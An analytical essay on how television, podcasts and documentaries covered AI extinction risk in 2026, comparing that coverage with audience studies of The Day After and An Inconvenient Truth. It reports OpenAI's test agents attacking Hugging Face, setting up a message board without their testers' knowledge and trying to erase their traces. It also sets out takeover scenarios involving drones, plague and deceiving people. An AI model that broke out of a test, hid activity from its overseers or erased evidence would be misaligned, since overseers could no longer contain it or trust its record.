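The *60 Minutes* interview introduced many Americans to his warning. According to Fortune (2023), he feared that AI would put a whole class of people out of work, called on governments to promise not to build battlefield robots, and was not sure that anyone could stop machines from wanting to take over. A later Fortune article described his worry about jobs as a change of mind, but he had already expressed it in this interview.

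His figures are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024) presents his estimate of 10 to 20 percent as an increase from 10 percent, but describes the earlier figure as the chance of a catastrophic outcome and the later one as the chance of extinction. On *Newsnight* he again gave 10 percent, but for a single decade. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 27 percent over thirty years, which is higher than his 2024 estimate.

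It would be a mistake to read too much into this, because on *Newsnight* he was judging somebody else's estimate and said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his statement in Holt's film that superintelligence will emerge in the next 10 to 20 years. To put the risk at 10 percent within a decade, he would have to think that superintelligence might well arrive early, or that AI could kill everyone without it.

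*Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire reacted to the figure with "Wow… oh my God", and asked how AI could do it. Hinton said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating. When she insisted on an example, he mentioned biological and computer viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos AI could cause just by talking to people, according to The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026). Derbyshire was right to insist, because an audience can't judge such a claim without hearing how it could happen. Hinton's reluctance is still understandable, since any single scenario invites the reply that people could prevent that one.

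In other respects Hinton has become more specific. In 2023 he called Google a "proper steward" of the technology. In a Guardian interview on 3 November 2026, before a screening of Holt's film, he said that Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks and don't care about them. He compared the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*, said, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He meant something like a cyberattack on the power supply or a week-long failure of the financial system.

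That forecast, unlike Hinton's extinction estimates, can be proved wrong by a known date, the end of 2027. If it comes true, it will show that AI can do serious damage and that he foresaw it, but not that extinction is likely. Hinton himself said that people could recover from such an event.

Hinton has also become clearer about what to do. On *60 Minutes* he could see no safe path, but by November 2026 he wanted an independent regulator to test AI models as the American drug regulator tests medicines, Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports. He told *Channel 4 News* that companies should slow down. They should also train AI to behave well instead of pursuing its goals at any cost, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. The training proposal describes the aim of alignment research but gives no method for achieving it.

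### What a founder's regret can support

Near the end of the film, Holt asks Hinton whether "we're all fucked". Hinton says it depends and he really doesn't know, then adds, "When I'm feeling slightly depressed, I think people are toast." His answer has force mainly because of who he is. He is honest about how little anyone knows, but an estimate or a reason would help the audience more than a description of his mood.

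Hinton's regret is less simple than a summary of the film suggests, because he regrets how things may turn out more than any decision of his own. In May 2023 he said that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it, as Fortune (2023) reported. In a BBC interview that Stellar Moments summarises, he said he would not undo his work, because he may have sped AI up "by a week or so". In November 2026 he said "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it", which TechRadar quoted in its headline. NDTV's report left out the "might".

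Holt's account depends on Hinton having made a larger difference. Holt told Creamer that no one on the planet was more responsible for the development of AI than Hinton. If the difference was closer to a week, Hinton is still an excellent witness to what happened, but the story of a creator who let something loose is less accurate.

A warning against one's own work deserves some extra trust. Hinton gains nothing obvious from saying that the field that brought him a Nobel Prize may end in disaster, and he gave up his job at Google to say it. Elements of Madness' *Sarcastically titled documentary* (2026) describes him as a good scientist who changed his view when the evidence changed, unlike the businessmen in the film. He is therefore probably sincere, but he could still be wrong.

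Hinton also understands how neural networks learn and why their makers cannot simply inspect a trained network to predict what it will do. One reason he gave for changing his mind was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and then share all of it directly, which human brains cannot do. Viewers could have weighed that technical reason for themselves, but Holt kept technical matters out, which made it easier to show that Hinton had changed his mind than to show why.

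The studio laughter from the 1980s also works as an argument, because Holt now finds it chilling and viewers may well conclude that people who doubt Hinton today will look just as foolish. But Hinton was right then about what machines could learn, and his present claim is about whether people can control them. He has also been wrong about timing. In 2016 he predicted that AI would read all medical scans within five years, and he now admits he was off by a factor of two or three.

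Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that people who work in AI are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. His point about predictions is a good reason to distrust anyone's predicted dates, but it applies as much to confident optimists in the industry as to Hinton, who left the industry in 2023.

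Expert authority is even weaker evidence when the experts disagree. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio fear a catastrophe and LeCun doesn't. A two-to-one majority in such a small group means little, and they won the prize for getting neural networks to learn, not for controlling machines smarter than they are. TechRadar's list of interviewees for Holt's film doesn't include LeCun.

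All three appear in the German documentary *KI – Die letzte Erfindung der Menschheit?* ("AI: humanity's last invention?"), which Philipp Grüll made for the Bavarian broadcaster BR. In the film, LeCun says that AI will not wipe out humanity as long as it is under control, which it will be if people develop it properly. Hinton replies that LeCun hugely underestimates the risk. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI*, LeCun is the only interviewee with such a relaxed view. He assumes that AI can be controlled, which is the point at issue, but viewers at least learn that a founder of the field disputes it.

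### Due impartiality

British broadcasters have a legal duty of due impartiality, which the regulator, Ofcom, enforces. The duty applies to all news, but in other programmes it covers only matters of political or industrial controversy and current public policy. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a channel doesn't have to give every view equal time. It can include other views elsewhere in the series or, on major matters, in a clearly linked programme at about the same time. A director may argue one side in an authored film if the channel makes clear that it is a personal view and also represents other views adequately.

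A science documentary can therefore fall partly inside the rule and partly outside it. The best-known case also involved Channel 4, which in March 2007 showed Martin Durkin's *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that denied people were causing climate change. Ofcom decided that due impartiality did not apply to the parts about the science, because by then the human cause of warming was no longer politically controversial. It did apply to the last part, about the effect of climate policies on poor countries, and Ofcom found that Channel 4 had broken the rule there.

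Most of Holt's film is biography and the history of an industry, which the duty doesn't normally cover. The warning about extinction is harder to classify because it is a forecast about technology that politicians and campaigners use to argue for and against regulation. Ofcom's reason for exempting Durkin's science doesn't fit it well, because experts still disagree about the danger from AI. The duty would apply most clearly to any passage in which someone called for a particular law.

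If it did apply, Channel 4 would need to show that it had given other views a proper hearing. Its news programme interviewed Hinton again within about a week of the broadcast. In Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, its reporter asked readers why they wouldn't listen to a man who had devoted his life to understanding AI. Kennedy did ask Hinton whether the worst scenarios were over the top, but interviewing him again adds little balance.

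The critics at Tribeca had no reason to apply a British rule. TheWrap's review noted how one-sided the film was and thought this suited Holt's purpose, while the reviewer in Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders* left feeling that she knew too much. British viewers have 20 working days after a broadcast to complain to Ofcom. Its ruling on Durkin's film came 16 months after Channel 4 showed it.

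## Television interviews and panel debates in September 2026

*Newsnight* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton on 9 September 2026, a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Over the next three weeks, news bulletins, podcasts and magazine programmes discussed whether AI could cause human extinction. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), an American public radio episode of 19 September, was already about the "feverish debate" itself.

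The story had begun in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, so the details were still fresh when Coxon left.

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then for only a few months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a sceptical Los Angeles Times commentary. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. CBS later gave that figure as Coxon's own, so the two men's statements may have been mixed up.

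The following weekend, the heads of the big AI companies agreed that development should slow down, according to the NPR radio report *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat to humanity* (Brumfiel, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a CBS interview that "we need to slow down" so that people's ability to understand and control the technology keeps up with it. *The AI Doc* was on Netflix by 15 September, when the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter, both warned of rogue AI at a gathering in Washington. President Trump disagreed. He told the United Nations the next week that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and he has called the fear of extinction a hoax.

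The argument about superintelligence was years old, but broadcasters could now cover it as news because a hack, a resignation and a quarrel between the president and the industry gave them specific events and named people to report on.

### CBS Sunday Morning on 27 September

David Pogue reported on AI existential risk for the CBS magazine programme *Sunday Morning*. The text version, CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, is about a thousand words long, or roughly seven minutes read aloud. In the video version, *AI risks*, Pogue (2026) interviews three experts who are worried and one who isn't.

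The three worried experts had all left AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over what he saw as recklessness, and Alex Turner left Google's AI division in protest in the summer of 2026. Andrew Ng, the sceptic, co-founded Google Brain and now teaches and invests in AI companies. Pogue mentions Ng's investments, whereas Chris Paine did not mention Elon Musk's in 2018.

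Pogue is less careful with the argument. To explain why AI might wipe people out, he tells viewers, "The key is that AI will soon be much smarter than we are." Many researchers dispute this claim, the first step of the case for existential risk, but Pogue presents it as background. Nobody in his report suggests that present methods might not lead to superintelligence. He also dates the attack on Hugging Face to May, two months too early.

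Ng objects to a later step. He thinks the extinction scenarios assume that tiny errors grow into catastrophes while nobody pays attention for a decade. The events of the summer support both him and his critics. OpenAI's agents set up a message board without their testers' knowledge, and the company later disclosed at least 13 similar incidents, so people were not watching closely enough. But the damage was limited, and people had time to respond. Ng's objection is strongest if AI improves gradually. Kokotajlo told Pogue he fears that AI will instead train its own successors and things will go "faster and faster", which could leave far less than a decade for corrections. Pogue interviewed the two men separately, so they did not answer each other.

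Ng also said that alarming statements are good publicity. Pogue asked why a company would advertise its product as dangerous and uncontrollable, and Ng replied that some businesses benefit from attention even when it raises doubts. That may be true of companies, but it doesn't explain the warnings of people who have left them.

Pogue introduces Ng by saying that Trump calls the concerns a hoax and is "not alone". This makes Ng's position sound closer to Trump's than it was. A hoax is a deliberate deception, but Ng's main point was that the scenarios are implausible, and people can sincerely believe implausible things.

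Pogue gives Hinton the last word, and Hinton says we don't know. He then argues that because anything is possible, people should work hard on what to do if a bad scenario happens. "Anything's possible" is a weak reason, since it would justify preparing for every imaginable danger. To decide how hard to work on this one, viewers would need at least a rough idea of how likely it is compared with others, and the only figure Pogue gives them is the 10 percent he attributes to Coxon.

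### Four envelopes on The Diary of a CEO

On 17 September, the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett had hosted a debate of more than two hours on the same question on his podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to Infobae, the debate had over 1.6 million YouTube views in less than a day. This count comes from the platform, unlike Musk's claim of 5 million views in 2018, but it doesn't show how many people watched to the end.

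Bartlett asked each of his four guests for an envelope containing their probability of extinction. Infobae's report also describes what each guest wanted done.

| Guest | Probability | What he meant | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist at the University of Louisville | Guaranteed | Extinction follows if anyone builds a general superintelligence | A ban on general superintelligence, but not on systems that do a single task |
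| Nate Soares, president of MIRI | Much more than 10% | Extinction | A global treaty to monitor large training runs |
| Ed Zitron, critic of the technology industry | 0, later 1% | At first, that language models won't lead to superintelligence; later, human error with chaotic software | Cuts to the companies' computing power, and arrests |
| Andrew McAfee, researcher at MIT | About 0 | A rounding error | No slowdown on present evidence |

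Yampolskiy's and Zitron's first answers are compatible, although they seem far apart. Yampolskiy gave the probability of extinction if somebody builds a superintelligence, and Zitron didn't think language models would lead to one. If there is no chance of building a superintelligence, there is no risk from it, even if Yampolskiy is right that it would certainly kill everyone. The two men disagreed mainly about what language models can become, which the envelopes didn't show.

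When Bartlett asked again at the end, Zitron said 1 percent. He explained that he was thinking of people who connect faulty software to critical infrastructure and make a mistake, not of machines with a will of their own. He could consistently have kept his zero for a machine takeover, so the new figure was not really a concession to Yampolskiy and Soares. An infrastructure accident could kill a great many people by cutting off power or water, though it is hard to see how it would kill everyone on Earth.

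Another problem with McAfee's rounding error is that even a very small probability can matter when everyone could die. He argued that slowing AI leads to deaths, since about 40,000 people a year die in road accidents (roughly the American figure) and self-driving cars would prevent at least 90 percent of those deaths. By his figures, a one-year delay would mean 36,000 more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a delay that reduced the chance of extinction by one in 228,000 would save as many lives on average. A risk a thousand times larger than that would still be zero when rounded to the nearest percent.

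McAfee could fairly reply that the delay might not reduce the risk, and that AI may save many more lives through medicine than through safer driving. But governments could restrict the largest training runs without delaying self-driving cars, which are the kind of single-task system that even Yampolskiy would keep.

McAfee named evidence that would change his mind, which few speakers in these debates do. He would ask for regulation if an AI system took over the driverless Waymo taxis in San Francisco, ran people over, and nobody could switch it off for a week or a month. This test is clear but very demanding, because people would already have lost control of something dangerous by the time it was met.

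Despite the differences in their envelopes, the guests agreed on several points. All four accepted the facts of the Hugging Face attack, and McAfee said OpenAI had done a terrible job of building the isolated environment. Zitron objected only to the statement that "the AI" had attacked a company. He blamed the businesses behind it and compared the situation to a chimpanzee with a gun. All four also agreed that the companies were acting recklessly, as Zitron pointed out to the pessimists. Infobae concluded that nobody can win a debate about the apocalypse, but that a majority already agrees on who is responsible.

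Bartlett also wondered why the heads of AI companies talk about extinction in public. He suggested that if they kept quiet about what their staff discuss internally, employees would resign and tell everyone. Soares agreed, but neither had data. Coxon's case doesn't fit the theory well, since Anthropic's leaders had warned about the dangers of AI for years and he left anyway.

### Stephanie Hare and Nate Soares on the BBC

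In the week before 2 November, Soares faced a different kind of critic, the technology researcher and broadcaster Stephanie Hare, on the BBC News programme *AI Decoded*. Isackson (2026) writes in *The Luxury of Discussion* that Hare defended the "luxury" of open discussion that liberal democracies have. Soares warned that AI companies were in an unrestrained race towards disaster.

These positions are compatible, because a country can value open debate and still have too little time for it. They would conflict only over what to do if the companies built something dangerous before the debate was settled, and nobody can say when that would be.

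Isackson thought both speakers had missed the main issue. He asked whether a debate can be open when AI companies have enormous financial power and answer to nobody for it, and he would have preferred to discuss who makes the decisions and in whose interests. Zitron's complaint is similar. Those questions deserve another programme, but debates would still need to address whether anyone can control AI. If Soares is right about superintelligence, a publicly owned laboratory could lose control of it just as a private one could.

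The BBC's duty of due impartiality gives its producers a reason to invite someone like Hare to answer Soares. Bartlett's podcast is not a licensed broadcast and has no such duty, but he still invited two sceptics and two pessimists and gave them far more time than most news programmes could.

### Doom Debates

Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who believes AI may well kill everyone, started an online show called *Doom Debates* in the summer of 2024. In an annual review of the show, Shapira (2026) says he aims to help millions of people see that superintelligence is an imminent danger and to improve the quality of the debate. He thinks most people already say they worry about extinction but go about their lives, and he wants to close this "urgency gap". He adds that he would almost want to "fearmonger a little bit".

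A good debate may leave viewers less worried, so a host who wants them to worry more has a reason to choose weaker opponents or press them harder. Shapira (2026) does at least tell viewers where he stands, giving his own p(doom) as 50 percent in *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*. As the title suggests, he counts raising another person's number as a success.

*Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, the show's fundraising page on Manifund, lists production costs of $150,000 a year, including the producer's $120,000 salary. Shapira takes no pay. Advertising and subscriptions bring in only about $10,000 a year. Viewers have given more than $250,000 in total, including $200,000 from one person. Based on the ranges Shapira lists for the other donors, that person gave between half and three quarters of all donations. The page accurately describes the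 show as almost entirely "viewer funded", but the phrase could easily suggest a broader base of support than the show has.

The audience of *Doom Debates* is small by the standards of television. In September 2026 people watched over 20,000 hours of it a month on YouTube and downloaded the podcast more than 10,000 times a month. If each of the 1.6 million views of Bartlett's debate lasted only five minutes, they would total about 133,000 hours, more than *Doom Debates* gets on YouTube in six months. Shapira hopes to grow the audience 10- to 100-fold within three years.

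Michaël Trazzi, a podcaster and early donor, worried on Shapira's fundraising page that a show about "doomers" fighting everyone else could make people see an apocalyptic cult instead of a technical field. Another commenter suggested ending each debate by asking both sides what evidence would change their minds, then checking the answers later. Shapira said he would try it with some guests. This would be better than asking for a probability, as McAfee's answer about the taxis shows.

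According to Shapira, his best-known debate, between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, came out in November 2025 and lasted 1 hour and 51 minutes. The motion was to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, argued that no law could define superintelligence without also banning useful systems. He expected that by about 2030 a system might have largely solved mathematics and be a better lawyer and programmer than any person, without posing the dangers Tegmark feared.

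Tegmark replied that a law wouldn't need a definition. Companies would have to show a regulator that the harms were acceptably small, as the builder of a nuclear reactor has to show that a meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Ball answered that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing system, not a ban. He added that regulators approve an aircraft by checking its parts against standards, which is much harder with a system that can do almost anything. He also said that threatened industries would use the regulator to block competition. The exchange was more useful than most of the Munk Debate because the motion concerned a policy and the speakers had time to find out what they disagreed about.

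Long discussions could still contain factual errors. In the transcript published by Shapira, Tegmark says that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is around 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American, because the US regulator had refused to approve the drug. The correct story would have supported Tegmark's argument much better. Ball moved straight on to licensing without correcting him.

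Shapira advertises the debate as "90% vs. 0.01%", Tegmark's and Ball's values of p(doom), but the two men made different assumptions. Tegmark's figure assumed that the world continues to have nothing like a drug regulator for AI. Ball suspected that none of the leading companies would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the American government. Someone could agree with Tegmark about a world without safeguards and with Ball that companies would be careful. Ball's assumption covers only a model's release, and the July attack happened during testing.

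Other guests have estimated the chances of other outcomes. Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc*, told Shapira in *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!* that the chance of a "bad future" was more than 50 percent if nothing changes, though such a future need not include extinction. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, Kokotajlo told Borel and Rothschild (2024), on a podcast for the science magazine Undark, that the chance of AI killing everyone was about 20 percent and the chance of some catastrophe about 70 percent. A presenter could make him sound moderate or extreme by choosing which figure to quote.

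Percentages suit television because they are short, sound precise, and are easy for a presenter to compare. Bartlett could have made the comparison fair by printing the same outcome, period and assumption about government action on every envelope, with little loss of drama.

### How would it actually kill people?

Presenters and columnists keep asking how AI would wipe out humanity. Steinberg put the question to Google's chatbot Gemini in his *Chicago Sun-Times* column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* It answered with categories such as "goal misalignment" and wrote that a system would "neutralize" people who got in its way. "Again, how?" Steinberg asked. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for *The American Conservative* also asked a chatbot, and found some of its ideas "scarily plausible". He had lived through predictions of nuclear and climate catastrophe and was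 sceptical of another one, but less so after reading the answers. Chatbots repeat what people have written about the subject, so their answers are not independent evidence.

When asked how an AI could wipe out humanity, speakers often explain why it might try. Hinton told Pogue to imagine an AI system with the goal of reducing carbon dioxide, which works out that the best way is to "get rid of people". That explains why a machine might do it but not how, which is what Steinberg wanted to know. On NPR, Geoff Brumfiel told the well-known story of a machine that makes paper clips, mines ever more iron ore, and decides to get rid of the people who try to shut it down. Brumfiel admitted that it sounds silly, then compared it to the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents seemed to know that people didn't want them to break into another system and did it anyway. The comparison is fair as far as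 motive goes, but it doesn't support the end of the story, because the agents were trying to do well on a test and had no means of physically harming anyone.

Turner, on CBS, came closest to explaining how AI could kill everyone. He imagined a business telling its AI system to make as much money as possible, and the system taking this literally and seizing control with remote drone strikes and perhaps a plague. Such weapons could kill large numbers of people, but he had no time to explain where the system would get them or why nobody would survive.

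In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, looked more closely at nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means of extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times commentary, they concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. The commentary adds that all three methods require human action. However, an AI system could pay or deceive people into acting for it, much as Thomas Larsen suggested with his example of a virus. Constraints that apply to any attempt, such as the difficulty of reaching isolated populations, are a stronger reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction.

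Some speakers refuse to give a scenario. Shapira, in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, says that he can't predict exactly how AI would kill everyone, only why it seems likely. Speakers usually compare this to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. A beginner who could predict those moves could also block them. Rejecting one scenario therefore doesn't refute the argument. But people know that grandmasters beat beginners from many games played under the same rules, and nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity. The real world may also limit even a brilliant opponent, who would still have to wait for a factory to build something or for a disease to spread.

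Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, debated Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman accepted that AI may do serious damage but asked why the damage would be irreversible, since people usually get a chance to respond after a disaster that falls short of extinction. Shapira replied that he didn't see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button to stop everything. Korman thought the government could always step in, if necessary by bombing the company with drones.

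Korman's question is better than the usual one because it doesn't require guessing the weapon. The answer depends on how much warning people would get and whether they would use it, and there is some evidence on both. The Hugging Face attack was a warning, and the heads of the big companies responded by saying they should slow down. But the systems involved left traces for investigators to find, and some of the agents had tried to erase theirs. A more capable system might succeed, which would take away the second chance Korman is counting on.

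The later stages of that debate included an "ideological Turing test", in which someone tries to state the other side's view as convincingly as its own supporters would. Few television programmes attempt this. Unlike a percentage, the test would show viewers whether the speakers understood each other.

### Rumman Chowdhury's objection

Yampolskiy gave an even more extreme number in a debate with Rumman Chowdhury, a former United States science envoy for AI. The host, Matthew Moore, also invited the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo. *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*, posted by seemorerocks, repeats the programme's description, which gives Yampolskiy's forecast as a 99.9 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a century.

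Chowdhury called such predictions unscientific and alarmist. Michael Vermeer, who works on security risks at RAND, made a criticism similar to Heidy Khlaaf's, calling extinction forecasts "prophecies" that rely on untestable assumptions.

The objection is very strong against 99.9 percent. If the argument for extinction has four steps, a person must be about 99.975 percent sure of each one to reach that figure, leaving a one in 4,000 chance that any given step is wrong. Experts make mistakes in arguments far more often than that. The figure is also unconditional, at least in the programme's description. Yampolskiy wants a ban on general superintelligence, so to be 99.9 percent sure that AI will wipe out humanity, he would have to be almost certain that his own proposal will fail.

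Confident forecasts of safety, such as Ball's 0.01 percent and Zitron's first answer of zero, also depend on assumptions about machines that nobody has built, and Chowdhury's standard would rule them out too. Removing all the numbers wouldn't remove the risk, and people would still have to decide what to do without a reliable estimate, as they do with many new technologies.

Chowdhury also argued that AI is a tool and that technology companies use the fear of rogue machines to escape responsibility. Descriptions of the July attack partly support her. "AI went rogue" makes the software sound like the culprit, whereas "OpenAI failed to contain software it was testing" names a company that could be sued. The Los Angeles Times commentary favors the second description, as did Zitron.

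People who predict extinction can still hold the companies responsible. On Bartlett's podcast, Zitron said it was time to start arresting people, and Yampolskiy, who had just called extinction guaranteed, said he agreed with that direction. Tegmark proposed a regulator that would give companies more responsibility than they have now. When Ball told him that companies are already liable for harm they cause recklessly, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with a disaster of that size.

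At the end of September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus included a warning about "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't told. The warning may therefore protect Anthropic against claims from its own investors, but not from anyone else its systems might harm.

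## Measured effects of earlier films on nuclear war and climate

No published study has measured the effect of *The AI Doc*, but researchers did measure the effects of two earlier productions about large-scale catastrophe, the television drama *The Day After* (1983) and the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006).

### The Day After and the panel that followed it

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. It follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear war and its aftermath. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), about 100 million people watched, and 62 percent of the households watching television at the time had it on. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million.

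The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he did not want to "preach to the converted" and hoped to reach people who were waiting for a sitcom. The size of the audience suggests he succeeded, so self-selection was probably weaker than it is for a documentary that people pay to see.

Supporters of a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped the superpowers from adding to their arsenals, ran an impact campaign for the film independently of ABC, with viewing parties and discussion guides. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives attacked the film as propaganda, and *Newsweek* put it on the cover. Many Americans who never saw the film therefore heard a great deal about it.

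Straight after the film, ABC showed a live edition of its discussion programme *Viewpoint*. The host, Ted Koppel, first interviewed the Secretary of State, George Shultz, who said the film showed why the United States had long tried to prevent nuclear war. The panel included Henry Kissinger, a former Secretary of State, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had warned that even a small nuclear war could chill the climate enough to threaten human survival. Kissinger called the film simple-minded and objected to making policy by "scaring ourselves to death". Before the broadcast, Time's *The Nightmare Comes Home* described the programme as a "decompression chamber" for viewers and a platform for both sides. People surveyed the next day could have been reacting to the film, the panel or the weeks of publicity.

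### More attention and worry, but the same policy views

Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. They could compare respondents who had watched with those who had not, although the respondents had chosen for themselves whether to watch. They published results in 1985 and a fuller account in 1989. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman published another study in 1985. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed both projects and about a dozen others.

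| Outcome | Result across the studies in Fiske's review |
|---|---|
| Attention | People thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks |
| Expectations | They became more pessimistic about food, medical care, shelter and their own survival |
| Worry | It rose for some people, though not in every study, and the emotional effect lasted at least two weeks |
| Policy views | No measurable change on arms control or defence spending |
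| Action | More people contacted anti-nuclear groups, mainly for information |

Feldman and Sigelman found the increases in attention and worry mostly among less educated viewers. They also found that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. The coverage may have made people think about nuclear war, or people who were already thinking about it may have looked for more to read.

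*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) provides better evidence that publicity mattered. It reports that many of the changes occurred in the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. Subtracting the non-viewers' change from the viewers' change would have suggested that the film did very little. That result would have been misleading because the broadcast and the argument around it did have an effect, and the non-viewers were no longer an unaffected comparison group.

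Fiske's review concluded that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on whether they felt able to influence the government. Schofield and Pavelchak report changes in both, with people feeling less able to make a difference. Their result deserves some weight because they questioned the same people twice, but it comes from one survey, while Fiske summarised many. They also found that people, especially viewers, were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, though people can easily state an intention without acting on it.

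Fiske gives several reasons why policy views did not change. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a freeze if both superpowers took part, so support had little room to grow. The film showed what a nuclear war would do but did not discuss how to prevent one. People also tend to form political opinions over many years, through their families, social groups and major events. She argues that a film mainly makes people think more about an issue, which strengthens the reactions they already have. Overpeck's example of two families interviewed on a television news programme fits this argument. The family that favoured a freeze saw the film as a slap in the face to the complacent, while the family that opposed one saw it as propaganda.

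Crossen and colleagues instead ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. Other news is less likely to change people's answers over a few hours than over several weeks. They found no shift in views on armaments or nuclear war, but support for President Reagan rose. They interpret this as people rallying behind their leader, which neither the film's supporters nor its opponents had expected. Surveys taken the same evening can't show whether the gain lasted, or detect opinions that people form only after discussing the film.

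Long-term trends in public opinion can also hide a film's effect. In a master's thesis, Powell notes that Americans' expectations of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when ABC showed *The Day After*. If the film had briefly raised those expectations while the longer trend lowered them, surveys taken several months apart could have shown no change.

Evidence of public action is mixed. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count the calls they received, while Fiske writes that there was no flood of calls. Call volume is weak evidence unless we know how many calls the White House usually received. Crossen and colleagues examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new movement.

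None of these surveys could detect an effect on the few people who controlled the weapons. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed". But Overpeck finds no immediate change in Reagan's foreign policy, and Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe.

### Surveys of An Inconvenient Truth

*An Inconvenient Truth* presents former Vice President Al Gore's case that climate change is happening and dangerous. It opened across the United States on 2 June 2006 and earned about $24 million in cinemas there.

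Jessica Nolan surveyed a group of cinema-goers and a group of students for *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010). After watching the film, people knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions. But greater willingness did not necessarily lead to action, according to The Conversation's summary of the results in *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*.

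A study of a later climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, shows how strongly cinema audiences can self-select. The film's makers wanted "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists", according to Howell. *Lights camera action* reports that viewers were already much more concerned about the climate than the general public. The film increased their concern and motivation further, but these effects had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later.

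Researchers can avoid self-selection by deciding who watches. *An inconvenient truth? Can a film really affect psychological mood* describes an experiment designed to test whether being better informed about global warming causes people to feel less responsible for it, since an earlier study had found only a correlation. The Conversation also mentions a British study in which people who watched selected clips of Gore's film felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived. Such experiments are good at isolating the effect of the material shown, but less good at predicting what people do after seeing a film at the cinema.

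A much-quoted poll result is weak evidence that the film had a far larger effect. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that human activity was warming the Earth rose from 41 percent in June 2006 to 50 percent in July, then fell to 47 percent in August. Pew first asked the question in June, when the film was already in cinemas. The economist Grant Jacobsen estimates that 3.7 million people saw the film in American cinemas, less than 2 percent of the country's adults. Even if all of them had changed their minds, that alone would have moved the poll by less than 2 points. News coverage and conversation could have spread the film's message more widely, but the poll results aren't enough to distinguish this from other causes or chance.

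### Jacobsen's study of carbon offsets

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, measured behavior using records of 12,902 carbon offsets that people bought from the non-profit Carbonfund between March 2006 and March 2008. Offset buyers pay for projects meant to reduce emissions, such as renewable energy or tree planting. An individual could offset a year's direct emissions for about $100.

The film's distributor gave him a list of the 1,389 zip codes where cinemas showed it. He then split the 3,917 zip codes where anyone had bought an offset during the two years into two groups. The 3,029 within 10 miles of a showing formed the treatment group, and the other 888 formed the comparison group. His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same period.

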